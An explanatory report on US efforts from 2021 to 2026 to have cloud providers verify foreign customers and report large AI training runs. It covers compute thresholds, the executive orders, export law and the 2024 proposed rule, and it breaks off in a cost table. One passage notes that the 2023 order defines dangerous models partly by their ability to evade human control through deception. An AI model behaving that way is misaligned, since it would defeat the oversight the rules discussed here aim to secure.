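# United States attempts to make cloud providers oversee AI training, 2023 to 2025

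## How AI training on rented computers works, and what the supplier can see

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States government tried several times to have cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, help monitor who trains large AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on foreign customers who trained such models. The Commerce Department drafted a rule for these reports in 2024, and in January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped most of this, and in November 2026 BIS introduced a narrower licensing rule. All of these measures depended on how the cloud business works, particularly on how much a provider can tell about what its customers are doing.

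### What a cloud provider rents out

The most basic kind of cloud service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processors, storage and networking and runs its own choice of software on them, without the cost of maintaining the machines (JD Supra, *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*). A platform service also provides an operating system and programming tools, so the customer brings only code and data. Software as a service is a finished program, such as a chatbot that people use in a browser. Anyone who wants to train a new model needs infrastructure, or a platform that can run any code the customer chooses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how providers could help regulate AI, makes the same distinction and leaves out services that only give access to a ready-made model.

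A training run is the process by which a model learns from data. The total number of multiplications and additions in the run is the model's training compute. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip in 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations a second. Even at that speed, a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years for a large run, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and all of them must combine their results before the next step can start, so a slow connection between them leaves expensive hardware idle.

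Training therefore takes place on a computing cluster, which is many chips, usually in one place, connected by fast links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October rule that tightened controls on chips for China, described supercomputers in much the same way, as thousands of cores working in parallel in one location, and excluded computers that merely connect over the internet across long distances. This helps an overseer, because nobody rents a frontier-scale cluster by accident or without the provider noticing. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the customer usually negotiates it with a sales team and books the chips in advance.

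### What the provider can see

A provider learns a good deal about its customers simply by billing them and keeping the machines running. Heim and colleagues went through the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. Their findings come to roughly this:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
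|---|---|---|
| Account: name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, log-in times | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing: which chips, how many, for how long | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster: power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | To a degree, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machines: how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | To a degree, probably at a cost in speed |
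| The work itself: code, data, settings | No, by design | The provider has nothing to check |

A provider may know that an account has kept 20,000 chips busy for two months without knowing whether the customer is training a chatbot or a model of proteins. Providers promise not to look at customer data unless the law or maintaining the cluster requires it. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields code and data even from the company that owns the machine.

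A supplier can guess what kind of work a customer is running more easily than its purpose. Large-scale training tends to keep chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic inside the cluster and little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite software that told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy, using a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. They are right to be cautious about this result, because researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs in such studies themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and a 5 percent error rate is high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

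The amount of computing is the easiest thing to estimate, because the bill supplies most of the sum. Take a customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds. Suppose the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed on average, the rest going to waiting and moving data around:

20,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second × 5.18 × 10^6 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

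That is about two-fifths of 10^26, the threshold in several of the US rules. The same cluster would need about 146 days to reach that threshold.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 40 percent utilization figure. The invoice gives the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer gives the peak speed, but utilization is an assumption unless the provider measures it on the machines. At 100 percent, which no real run achieves, the same invoice gives 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here, and the customer's code determines which is used. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a customer reaches 10^26 with about 60,000 H100s over 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but the formula above gives nearly 1.6 × 10^26 for the same inputs. These estimates show the scale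 of a run well enough to pick out a customer worth questioning, but they are not much help in deciding a close case.

A bill also covers everything the customer did with the chips, so the total overstates the computing used for any single training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the computing of the final run, because of the experiments along the way. If a customer splits a run between two providers, each provider's bill understates it.

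### The case for providers as overseers

Microsoft had already called for customer checks on large-scale AI computing when Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023. They took the model from banking, where "know-your-customer" rules oblige a bank to establish who its clients are and to report suspicious ones. Under their scheme the duty would begin at a set amount of computing, at first roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The provider would identify the customer company and the people who ultimately own it, ask in general terms what the computing was for, keep records, and report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile that the government had drawn up. It would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. (The customer in the example above, at about 41 percent, would not set off the first.)

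Egan and Heim's best argument is a comparison with export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the United States cannot recall it or control its use. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, where the provider can meter it and turn it off, so the government can allow small uses, stop large ones and change its mind later. For that reason they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They preferred to require a license for computing above the threshold, and only for organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive US goods.

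Egan and Heim acknowledge that the banking precedent is weaker than it sounds. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers began splitting large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A computing threshold could similarly encourage customers to split up their workloads.

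In March 2024 Egan and Heim, now with six co-authors, widened the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives providers four roles. As a *securer*, the provider protects its buildings and networks so that nobody steals model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As a *record keeper*, it preserves usage data so that investigators can later connect a model to the company that trained it. As a *verifier*, it checks what customers claim, for instance that they trained several small models rather than one large one. As an *enforcer*, it withholds computing power, perhaps until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

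Providers could take on some of this immediately because they already keep the records and close accounts. Their security is decent against opportunistic thieves but, according to the study, almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Checking identities and counting operations looked feasible, but providers could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually help by letting a customer prove one fact about a run while keeping the rest private, but in 2024 nobody had shown that it worked in production.

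Any legal limit on AI training would need someone who can count the operations and refuse to supply more. When developers rent their chips, the cloud provider can do both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international "pause button" on AI, therefore calls for cloud providers to deny computing above a threshold to any user they have not verified.

### Objections

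Much of the doubt concerns customers who do not want the provider to recognize their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found that providers already have data on the core indicators a regulator would want, but that classifying workloads had been shown to work only with cooperative customers. It also found that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

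Later work in 2026 suggests that last point is too pessimistic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, told training apart from other work with 97 percent accuracy using only the power draw of a single chip, and their detector still worked against most of the disguises they tried. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got similarly strong results by learning what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. This method needs recordings that contain only permitted work, and if someone trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail without any sign. Both studies measured chips closely with special probes, which a provider could install because it owns its chips, though a cluster of tens of thousands of chips is a big step up from one. Probes also can't detect that the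 other half of a training run is at a competitor's data center.

Training compute may also be the wrong thing to count, because developers can improve a finished model's results by using more computing each time it answers a question. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that dangerous use of this kind probably would not stand out from a provider's ordinary traffic.

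European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States on privacy grounds, and Heim and colleagues expected a unilateral American duty to report on foreign customers to face the same legal problem. They answer that frontier training involves a handful of companies and that data protection law mostly protects individuals. This argument works for a scheme that applies only above a high threshold, but much less well for one that checks every foreign account.

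Industry mostly talked about lost business. SIIA (2024), the trade body of the software and information industry, told BIS that America's lead in cloud services was "by no means guaranteed" and that China had the largest group of infrastructure providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim, who supported the proposal, also thought that a scheme confined to the United States would push privacy-minded customers abroad and erode the American lead over time. They proposed an agreement with allies, backed as a last resort by a threat to withhold chips, which would work only while rival providers need American chips.

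Cloud providers usually had a financial stake in the frontier AI developers they would oversee, which made them poor overseers. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and in 2024 OpenAI was closely tied to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues thought these ties gave provider and developer unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they wanted outside scrutiny of the providers as well.

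### Exporting a chip and renting it out

US export law gave the government little control over AI training on rented computers. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. Shipping a controlled chip to a company in China is an export and needs a license, but the chip has not been exported if it stays in Virginia and the same company uses it over the internet.

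BIS took this position in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009. A company had asked how the regulations applied to cloud computing, and BIS (2009) replied that providing computational capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if the customer sent the results abroad. On that reading, a foreign developer could train a model on American machines and take the weights home without making the provider an exporter.

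The opinion had exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be exporting them. A provider also needed a license if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. Treasury sanctions might still apply. But the company had told BIS that it did not see the programs its customers ran, and a provider in that position will rarely know that its service is assisting such work.

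One passage is especially outdated. A license exception for computers barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the machines even remotely. BIS decided that the bar did not apply to cloud services where nobody could tell which machine a user was on. That made sense for a loose pool of shared computers, but it is harder to apply to a customer who reserves thousands of particular chips for months, and BIS had warned that different facts might bring different obligations. The principle still survived. In 2014 a company asked BIS whether the 2009 reasoning extended to programs that customers use online without downloading them (BIS, 2014). DeButts (2014), summarizing the reply and two earlier opinions, concluded that such providers could serve foreign users without export authorization.

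Someone commenting on BIS's 2022 chip controls observed that China might get the equivalent of a forbidden supercomputer by renting one. By October 2023, BIS had replied that it shared the concern that rented infrastructure could let China get around the controls, and that it was still considering what to do. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) quotes the exchange and takes it as a sign that the chip rules did not cover rentals, which is the natural reading.

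CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from a Georgetown University research center, advised BIS against controls on US companies that rent to Chinese customers. It argued that the more worrying route, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers outside China, was already controlled, because the October 2023 rule applied based on where a chip buyer has its headquarters. BIS later tried to close the gap anyway, most recently with the November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) presented as bringing remote access further into line with physical shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as contestable the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies.

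### The legal instruments and how they come undone

An *executive order* is the quickest measure to make and to undo, because the president signs it alone and a successor can revoke it the same way. It mostly instructs agencies, so a company may have nothing to obey until an agency writes a rule. The agency normally starts with a *proposed rule*, a draft for public comment that binds nobody, and can abandon it simply by not finishing it.

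An *interim final rule* is binding and takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The November 2026 rule came into force on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment. Removing such a rule requires another rule, which is slow in most fields of regulation. Export controls are different, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS make changes without prior notice and comment. BIS relied on that power in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The suspended rule, which extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, was published in September 2025. BIS suspended it that November and has prolonged the suspension to January 2027.

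*Guidance* is an agency's explanation of how it interprets its rules or plans to enforce them. It creates no new duty and the agency can replace it at any time, but it can matter more than the rule. For example, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though the rule's text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes further guidance that BIS had to issue a year after the announcement, reminding exporters that an older license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied.

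A *statute* is the hardest to get and to remove, since Congress has to pass a new law to repeal it. But many statutes only permit the executive to act. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. As Heim and colleagues noted, rules based on the act depend on the emergency continuing, and the act gives no comparable power over American developers.

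## The executive orders of 2021 and 2023 on foreign cloud customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the first presidential order on checking foreign cloud customers, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) linked it to the recent SolarWinds hack, in which intruders infected a company's software and targeted organizations that used it, including government agencies. The order did not concern AI. Almost three years later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 reused its definitions and legal basis to cover foreigners who train large AI models on American computers. Both orders directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers, but neither imposed requirements on the providers in the meantime.

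### Hackers on rented servers

A hacker abroad can rent an American server and attack American targets from it. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Trump (2021) wrote that such hackers tend to move to another server and destroy the evidence before officials can get information through legal process. Foreign resellers, which rent servers from American providers and rent them out to others, make this evasion easier because the provider may know only the reseller.

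O'Brien (2021) put the case more strongly in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, issued on the day of the signing. He called the lack of checks a "security loophole" and claimed that abuse of rented American infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at SolarWinds and the security firm FireEye. It is hard to believe that this was true of every incident, and O'Brien offered no evidence for it. The underlying complaint was still reasonable, since an investigator who has traced an attack to a server needs to know who rented it.

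Trump's 2021 order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account. Providers would record the customer's name, address, national identification number, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet. They would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times. The order covered accounts of any size, from a share of one machine to a dedicated server, and included free trials, so a foreign student trying out a server for a week would go through the same checks as a company renting thousands of chips. Commerce could exempt providers that followed good security practices against abuse.

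The order also provided for two "special measures" beyond identity checks. One would let Commerce ban or restrict accounts for people in a particular foreign country if it found that a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for hacking or supplying them to hackers. The other would let Commerce do the same for a particular foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing either measure, Commerce had to consider the harm to legitimate business and whether American providers would lose out to competitors.

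These special measures were the only part of either order aimed at cutting off customers for misusing cloud services. Trump's order did not let them take effect until 180 days after Commerce issued its final rules on identity checks.

Trump could act without Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) because the national emergency it requires already existed. Obama (2015) had declared it in *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* in response to cyberattacks from abroad, so that the Treasury could freeze the assets of those responsible. Trump kept that emergency in place and extended the response to cloud accounts.

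### The call for comments

The 180 days ran out on July 18, 2021. Chemical Facility Security News' *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM* (2021) records that Commerce sent a document to the White House for review on August 6 and got clearance on September 13. On September 24, Commerce published only an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule.

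In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the Department of Commerce asked whether a provider could check its foreign customers without also checking its American ones. It is hard to see how, since a foreign hacker can claim to live in the United States. The department also asked whether providers knew who was actually using machines rented through a reseller, how the required records would fit with European and Californian privacy law, and whether it should audit providers regularly or look into compliance only after someone had traced an attack to them.

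The public had until October 25 to respond, and the Department of Commerce received 21 comments, including one from ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank. The preamble to the department's later proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarizes them. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but most expected them to be a burden. They reported that providers did not all collect the same information from new customers, though they normally collected an email address and a payment method. Some hoped that providers could avoid the cost of the rules by following best practices, while others thought any exemption would defeat the rules' purpose. Several warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

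Some commenters thought the scheme would fail because competent hackers know how to get around an identity check. This is a serious objection for hacking, since an attacker may need one cheap server for a few days and can often get it with a stolen card and a false name. It is weaker for large-scale AI training, where the customer needs thousands of chips for weeks and usually negotiates with a sales team. Trump ordered the identity check to stop hackers, but it was probably better suited to overseeing AI training, which he had not mentioned.

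Commerce did not propose a rule for another two years.

### What Biden added in October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Subsections (c) to (e) of section 4.2 cover foreign cloud customers and take up about two of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Subsection (c) gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to propose a reporting rule. A provider would have to notify Commerce whenever a foreign person rented its machines to train a large AI model that might be able to help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity." At a minimum, the report had to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, though Commerce could require more. The subsection did not require the provider to get permission, wait for an answer or turn the customer away.

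A foreign developer could have avoided a rule limited to direct customers by going through a reseller, so the same subsection also covered foreign resellers. The US government has little power over a company in, say, Singapore that rents American servers and sublets them, but it can regulate the American provider. Under the rule that Biden wanted, a provider would have to bar a foreign reseller from supplying its services unless the reseller reported every training run by a foreign customer. The provider would then pass these reports on to Commerce. It would therefore have to police a business partner whose customer records it did not hold. If a reseller left a customer out, the provider would have to rely mainly on its own usage data to notice, though a run of the size Biden had in mind would be difficult to miss there.

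Subsection (d) gave Commerce a longer deadline of 180 days, or April 27, 2024, to propose rules on foreign resellers. The rules would require providers to ensure that these resellers verified the identity of every foreign customer, including customers with no interest in AI. The list of records follows the 2021 list almost word for word but leaves out the national identification number. Commerce could again exempt specific resellers or types of account.

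Subsection (e) handed Commerce the president's powers under IEEPA, so that it could put all this into effect.

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024, one day after the 90-day deadline. The proposal also covered the resellers' identity checks, three months ahead of their deadline, and the identity rules that Trump had ordered, which were two and a half years late.

### Instructions to Commerce, and no duty on providers

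For cloud providers, subsections (c) and (d) directed Commerce only to "propose regulations". Elsewhere in the same section, Biden directed Commerce to "require" reports from AI developers within 90 days, under a different statute, the Defense Production Act. If a foreign company had ordered 200,000 chips' worth of computing from an American provider the day after the signing, the order would not have required the provider to report it.

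The 2021 order also had to be implemented before it imposed any customer checks. Two days after Trump signed it, the law firm Wiley wrote in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order would impose these checks "if implemented".

Descriptions of the 2023 order were less careful. In a letter to Congress, Biden wrote that subsections (c) and (d) "impose" additional record-keeping and reporting requirements. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, mentioned requirements "mandated by" the order that their own scheme for checking customers could build on. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, listed IEEPA as already in use to mandate customer checks, although its text correctly described a proposed rule.

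According to the memo, an effective rule would also stop foreign companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips. Commerce would learn from the reports that a foreign company was training a large model in Virginia, for example, but it would need some other power to stop the training.

### Which training runs would count

Biden left it to Commerce to decide which models were large enough to matter, and to revise the answer as technology changed. Until Commerce did so, an interim threshold applied. It had two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

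- Training the model takes more than 10^26 operations.
- The training takes place on a computing cluster in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

Dividing the number of operations by the speed gives the shortest time in which a cluster of exactly that capacity could do such a run:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

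At the 40 percent utilization assumed in the previous section, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The number of H100 chips needed to reach a capacity of 10^20 operations per second depends on the number of bits used in the arithmetic. At the chip's peak speeds, it takes about 101,000 chips at 16 bits or about 50,000 at 8 bits. The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the number of bits, so either figure could apply. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the 8-bit figure because the chip is faster at 8 bits, but a provider that wanted to avoid a report could have argued for the 16-bit figure.

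Either number was very large for 2023. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a later think-tank analysis, found that a Chinese order for 1.3 million chips was over six times the size of Colossus, which it called the largest computing cluster in the world. That implies Colossus had roughly 200,000 chips, only about twice the 16-bit threshold. Few customers, if any, could have been renting clusters of 100,000 H100s from a cloud provider when Biden signed the order.

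Because a model had to meet both conditions, some very large training runs would not have been covered. The table shows whether some rentals of H100s would have been covered, with operations and capacity calculated for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

| Rental | Capacity at one site (operations per second) | Total operations | Over the interim threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 chips for 30 days | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
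| 110,000 chips for 10 days | 1.1 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No, too few operations |
| 20,000 chips for 150 days | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^26 | No, cluster too small |
| 50,000 chips at each of two sites for 60 days | 5.0 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^26 | No, neither site large enough |
| 60,000 chips for 90 days | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^26 | No at 16-bit, yes at 8-bit |

The customer with 20,000 chips does slightly more computing than the threshold allows but is still not reported, because it computes slowly. The customer with two sites does twice as much and is not reported either. Splitting a training run between data centers slows it down, but a developer who wanted to stay out of government records might accept the delay. A developer willing to train slowly could also avoid being reported while using a single site.

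Biden applied a different test to AI developers. Their reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the cluster used, and any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, even if it wasn't used to train such a model. The order gives no reason for the difference.

Requiring both conditions has a practical advantage. A provider knows the size of its own clusters, so it could rule out nearly all of its foreign customers without estimating how heavily they used their chips or asking what they were doing. It would need to estimate operations only for the handful who rented an enormous cluster, and at 40 percent utilization those customers would take about a month to reach the threshold. The rule would therefore raise few false alarms, but it would miss anyone who did the job more slowly or divided it up.

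Neither condition measures whether a model is good at hacking. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses how regulators can use computing power as a proxy for the risk a model poses. Biden's order did so bluntly, stating that any model over the interim threshold "shall be considered" to have potential capabilities for malicious use. The provider therefore did not have to judge a model's capabilities, which it could not have done because it does not see its customers' code or data. But the rule would also cover a very large weather model while missing a smaller model built to break into computers.

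### Training AI under a hacking emergency

In 2024, the Department of Commerce explained that it had put AI training and hacking in one rule because foreign hackers could rent large-scale computing to train models that would assist or automate their attacks. This was plausible, but it covered only a small part of what worried the Biden administration about AI. The 2023 executive order defines dangerous "dual-use" models partly by whether they could help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or could evade human control through deception, but its provisions on cloud customers mention neither risk.

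The likely reason is that the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) allows a president to use these powers only against a threat for which an emergency has been declared, and not "for any other purpose". A new threat needs a new declaration, and Biden did not make one for AI. He relied on the cyber emergency of 2015, so the order could cover only models that could help hackers. The 2021 order defined "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, which does not include designing a virus that infects people.

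For AI developers, Biden set a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The subsection on foreign cloud customers does not include this lower threshold. A foreign company could therefore have rented American machines to train a biology model with hundreds of times that many operations and remained below the interim threshold.

The statute also limited the duty to foreigners. Its powers over property apply where a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The rule would not cover an American company renting the same cluster for the same run. The order treated all foreigners alike, so providers would have to report a British university as well as a Chinese defense contractor.

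The orders' definition of a foreign person left a large loophole. Biden's 2023 order adopted the 2021 definition, under which a foreign person is anyone who is not a United States person, and a United States person includes any entity organized under American law. Read literally, this would let a Chinese developer set up a Delaware company and rent a cluster in its name without counting as a foreign customer, because neither order's definition considers who owns the company. Egan and Heim's proposal, published the same month as Biden's order, would have had providers identify the people who ultimately own a customer company.

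Despite these limits, the act gave the administration an existing legal basis for a reporting rule. It expressly lets a president require "any person" to keep records and furnish reports on the transactions it covers, which is almost exactly the power needed to make providers report. A company that breaks a rule issued under the act can face a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a large cluster rental may be worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither the reporting requirements nor the fines would apply to providers until Commerce issued a final rule.

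*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found Biden's use of IEEPA considerably less controversial than his use of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, which Republican officials and some industry groups had challenged as unlawful. However, IEEPA does not let a president restrict the export of "information or informational materials", and the memo noted that it was unclear whether this exception covered model weights. The answer would matter a great deal for a ban on sending weights abroad, but much less for a requirement to report who had rented a cluster.

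In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, because the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Reporting rules for cloud providers look safer. The Court described the act's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an American provider with a foreign customer fits that description well. Three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear authorization from Congress before a president uses an emergency statute for something of great economic importance. A provider could cite their reasoning against a sweeping ban on foreign customers, but the reasoning would be harder to use against a duty to keep records and file reports, which Congress wrote into the act. This still matters because Trump's 2021 order remained in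 force after he revoked Biden's in January 2025.

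## The 2024 proposed rule: identity checks on foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required every American cloud provider to run a customer identification program, a written procedure for finding out who its foreign customers are. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers' AI training runs. The proposal was not binding, but it was detailed enough to show what a provider's staff would have had to do.

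### Signing up a customer

The provider would first have had to determine whether a new customer was foreign. The proposal defined a US person as a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States. For a company, the provider would also have had to check the beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. The rest of the rule would have applied unless the customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons.

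The proposed rule would have closed much of the Delaware-company loophole in the two orders, since a foreign owner would have brought the company's account under the rule. The percentage test alone would have missed some owners, such as five founders with 20 percent each, who would all have fallen below the threshold. The provider would then have had to ask who actually ran the company, and Commerce was still inviting comments on what "substantial control" meant.

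Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain every detail on Trump's 2021 list except the national identification number, which Commerce thought unduly burdensome and unnecessary to check. The list included the customer's name and a log of the IP addresses the customer used. Commerce seems to have overlooked that most of this log could not exist before the account opened. It also added the places from which the customer would use the service and, for a company, the country of incorporation and the names of the beneficial owners.

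Commerce wrote in the preamble that every program would collect the listed data from all customers, but the text of the rule required the full list only for foreign customers and foreign owners. The difference would have been small in practice, because providers also had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person, so Americans would have had to show who they were to be excused.

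The provider then had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and foreign owner through documents, other methods such as a database check, or both. It needed only a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the person was. Commerce wanted the checks to be "risk-based", so a provider could presumably ask less of someone renting a small web server than of someone renting a large cluster. For failed checks, the written program had to set out when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while the provider kept trying to verify them, and when to close the account. The provider had to keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

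The proposal would have required each provider to certify to Commerce once a year that its program met the rule and that it had updated the program for new threats. On the certification form, the provider would have reported how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were and which tools it used to spot large AI training runs. It would also have reported how many foreign customers remained unverified and when it would cut each of them off. Commerce could have inspected the program or asked for an audit, and a willful violation could have brought up to 20 years in prison.

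### Resellers and foreign subsidiaries

The proposed rule required each foreign reseller to have its own customer identification program and made the American provider responsible for it. The provider had to collect each reseller's written program, file a yearly certification for it, and give Commerce a copy within ten days if asked.

Under the proposal, a provider had to take steps to close a foreign reseller's account if evidence showed that the reseller had no working identity-check program or was making no honest effort to keep hackers out. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce had no estimate of the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers had that information. It asked providers how hard it would be to end their contracts with resellers.

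The proposed rule probably would not have required identity checks by a foreign reseller that rented from another foreign reseller. In the preamble, Commerce used "foreign reseller" to mean a foreign person with an account at a US provider. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents from an American provider, and a second reseller in Vietnam rents from the one in Singapore. The Singaporean company would have had to identify the Vietnamese one as its customer, but on that wording the Vietnamese company would not have needed an identification program, and nobody would have had to identify its customers.

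Commerce also left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters in 2021 had argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order, which concerned threats from American cloud services. A foreign branch counted as American because it is legally part of the US company, while a subsidiary is a separate company. An American provider could therefore have avoided the identity checks for its European customers by serving them through an Irish subsidiary with its own data centers. If the subsidiary instead rented machines from its parent and resold them, it might have counted as a foreign reseller.

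### Special measures and exemptions

The proposal also set out how Commerce would use the special measures in the 2021 order, which were bans or restrictions on a foreign jurisdiction or a particular foreign person. Under the order, Commerce needed reasonable grounds to find that a "significant number" of people in the jurisdiction misused American cloud services, or that the person had a pattern of misusing them. For a jurisdiction, it would consider how much hacking came from there and whether the local authorities helped American investigators. It had to consult six other senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, and publish its reasons. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce renewed it.

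Commerce did not define a "significant number", and a populous country could reach one with an ordinary rate of crime. Commerce also contradicted itself on timing. Under the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule's text gave providers at least 180 days. Hackers tend to move quickly to new servers, so 180 days would give them ample time to do so before a measure took effect.

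None of these findings concerned AI training. If a check showed that a foreign customer was training a worrying model, Commerce could recommend precautions to the provider or review the deal under its existing rules on technology supply chains. Those rules were written for technology coming from foreign adversaries, so they were poorly suited to computing power that an American company rents out.

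A provider could avoid the identity checks, but not the AI reports, by running an approved program to prevent abuse. The program had to list the warning signs of hacking, watch for them, and respond, for example by suspending an account. When deciding whether to approve a program, Commerce would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped investigators and had joined a consortium that shared data on threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of how such programs and a consortium might work. For the study, the think tank consulted people who had done customer checks in finance.

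Industry liked the exemption more than any other part of the proposal in principle, but providers had little reason to rely on it. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade body whose members include major cloud providers, pointed out that Commerce set itself no deadline for deciding on an application. Commerce could also revoke an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centers, noted that one of the listed warning signs was circular, because a provider would see suspicious identity documents only if it was already collecting such documents.

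### Commerce's cost estimates

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure was a core group of cloud providers. For the higher one, Commerce added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although it thought that most of them did not resell cloud services. The estimated yearly costs, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, were:

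| Task | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
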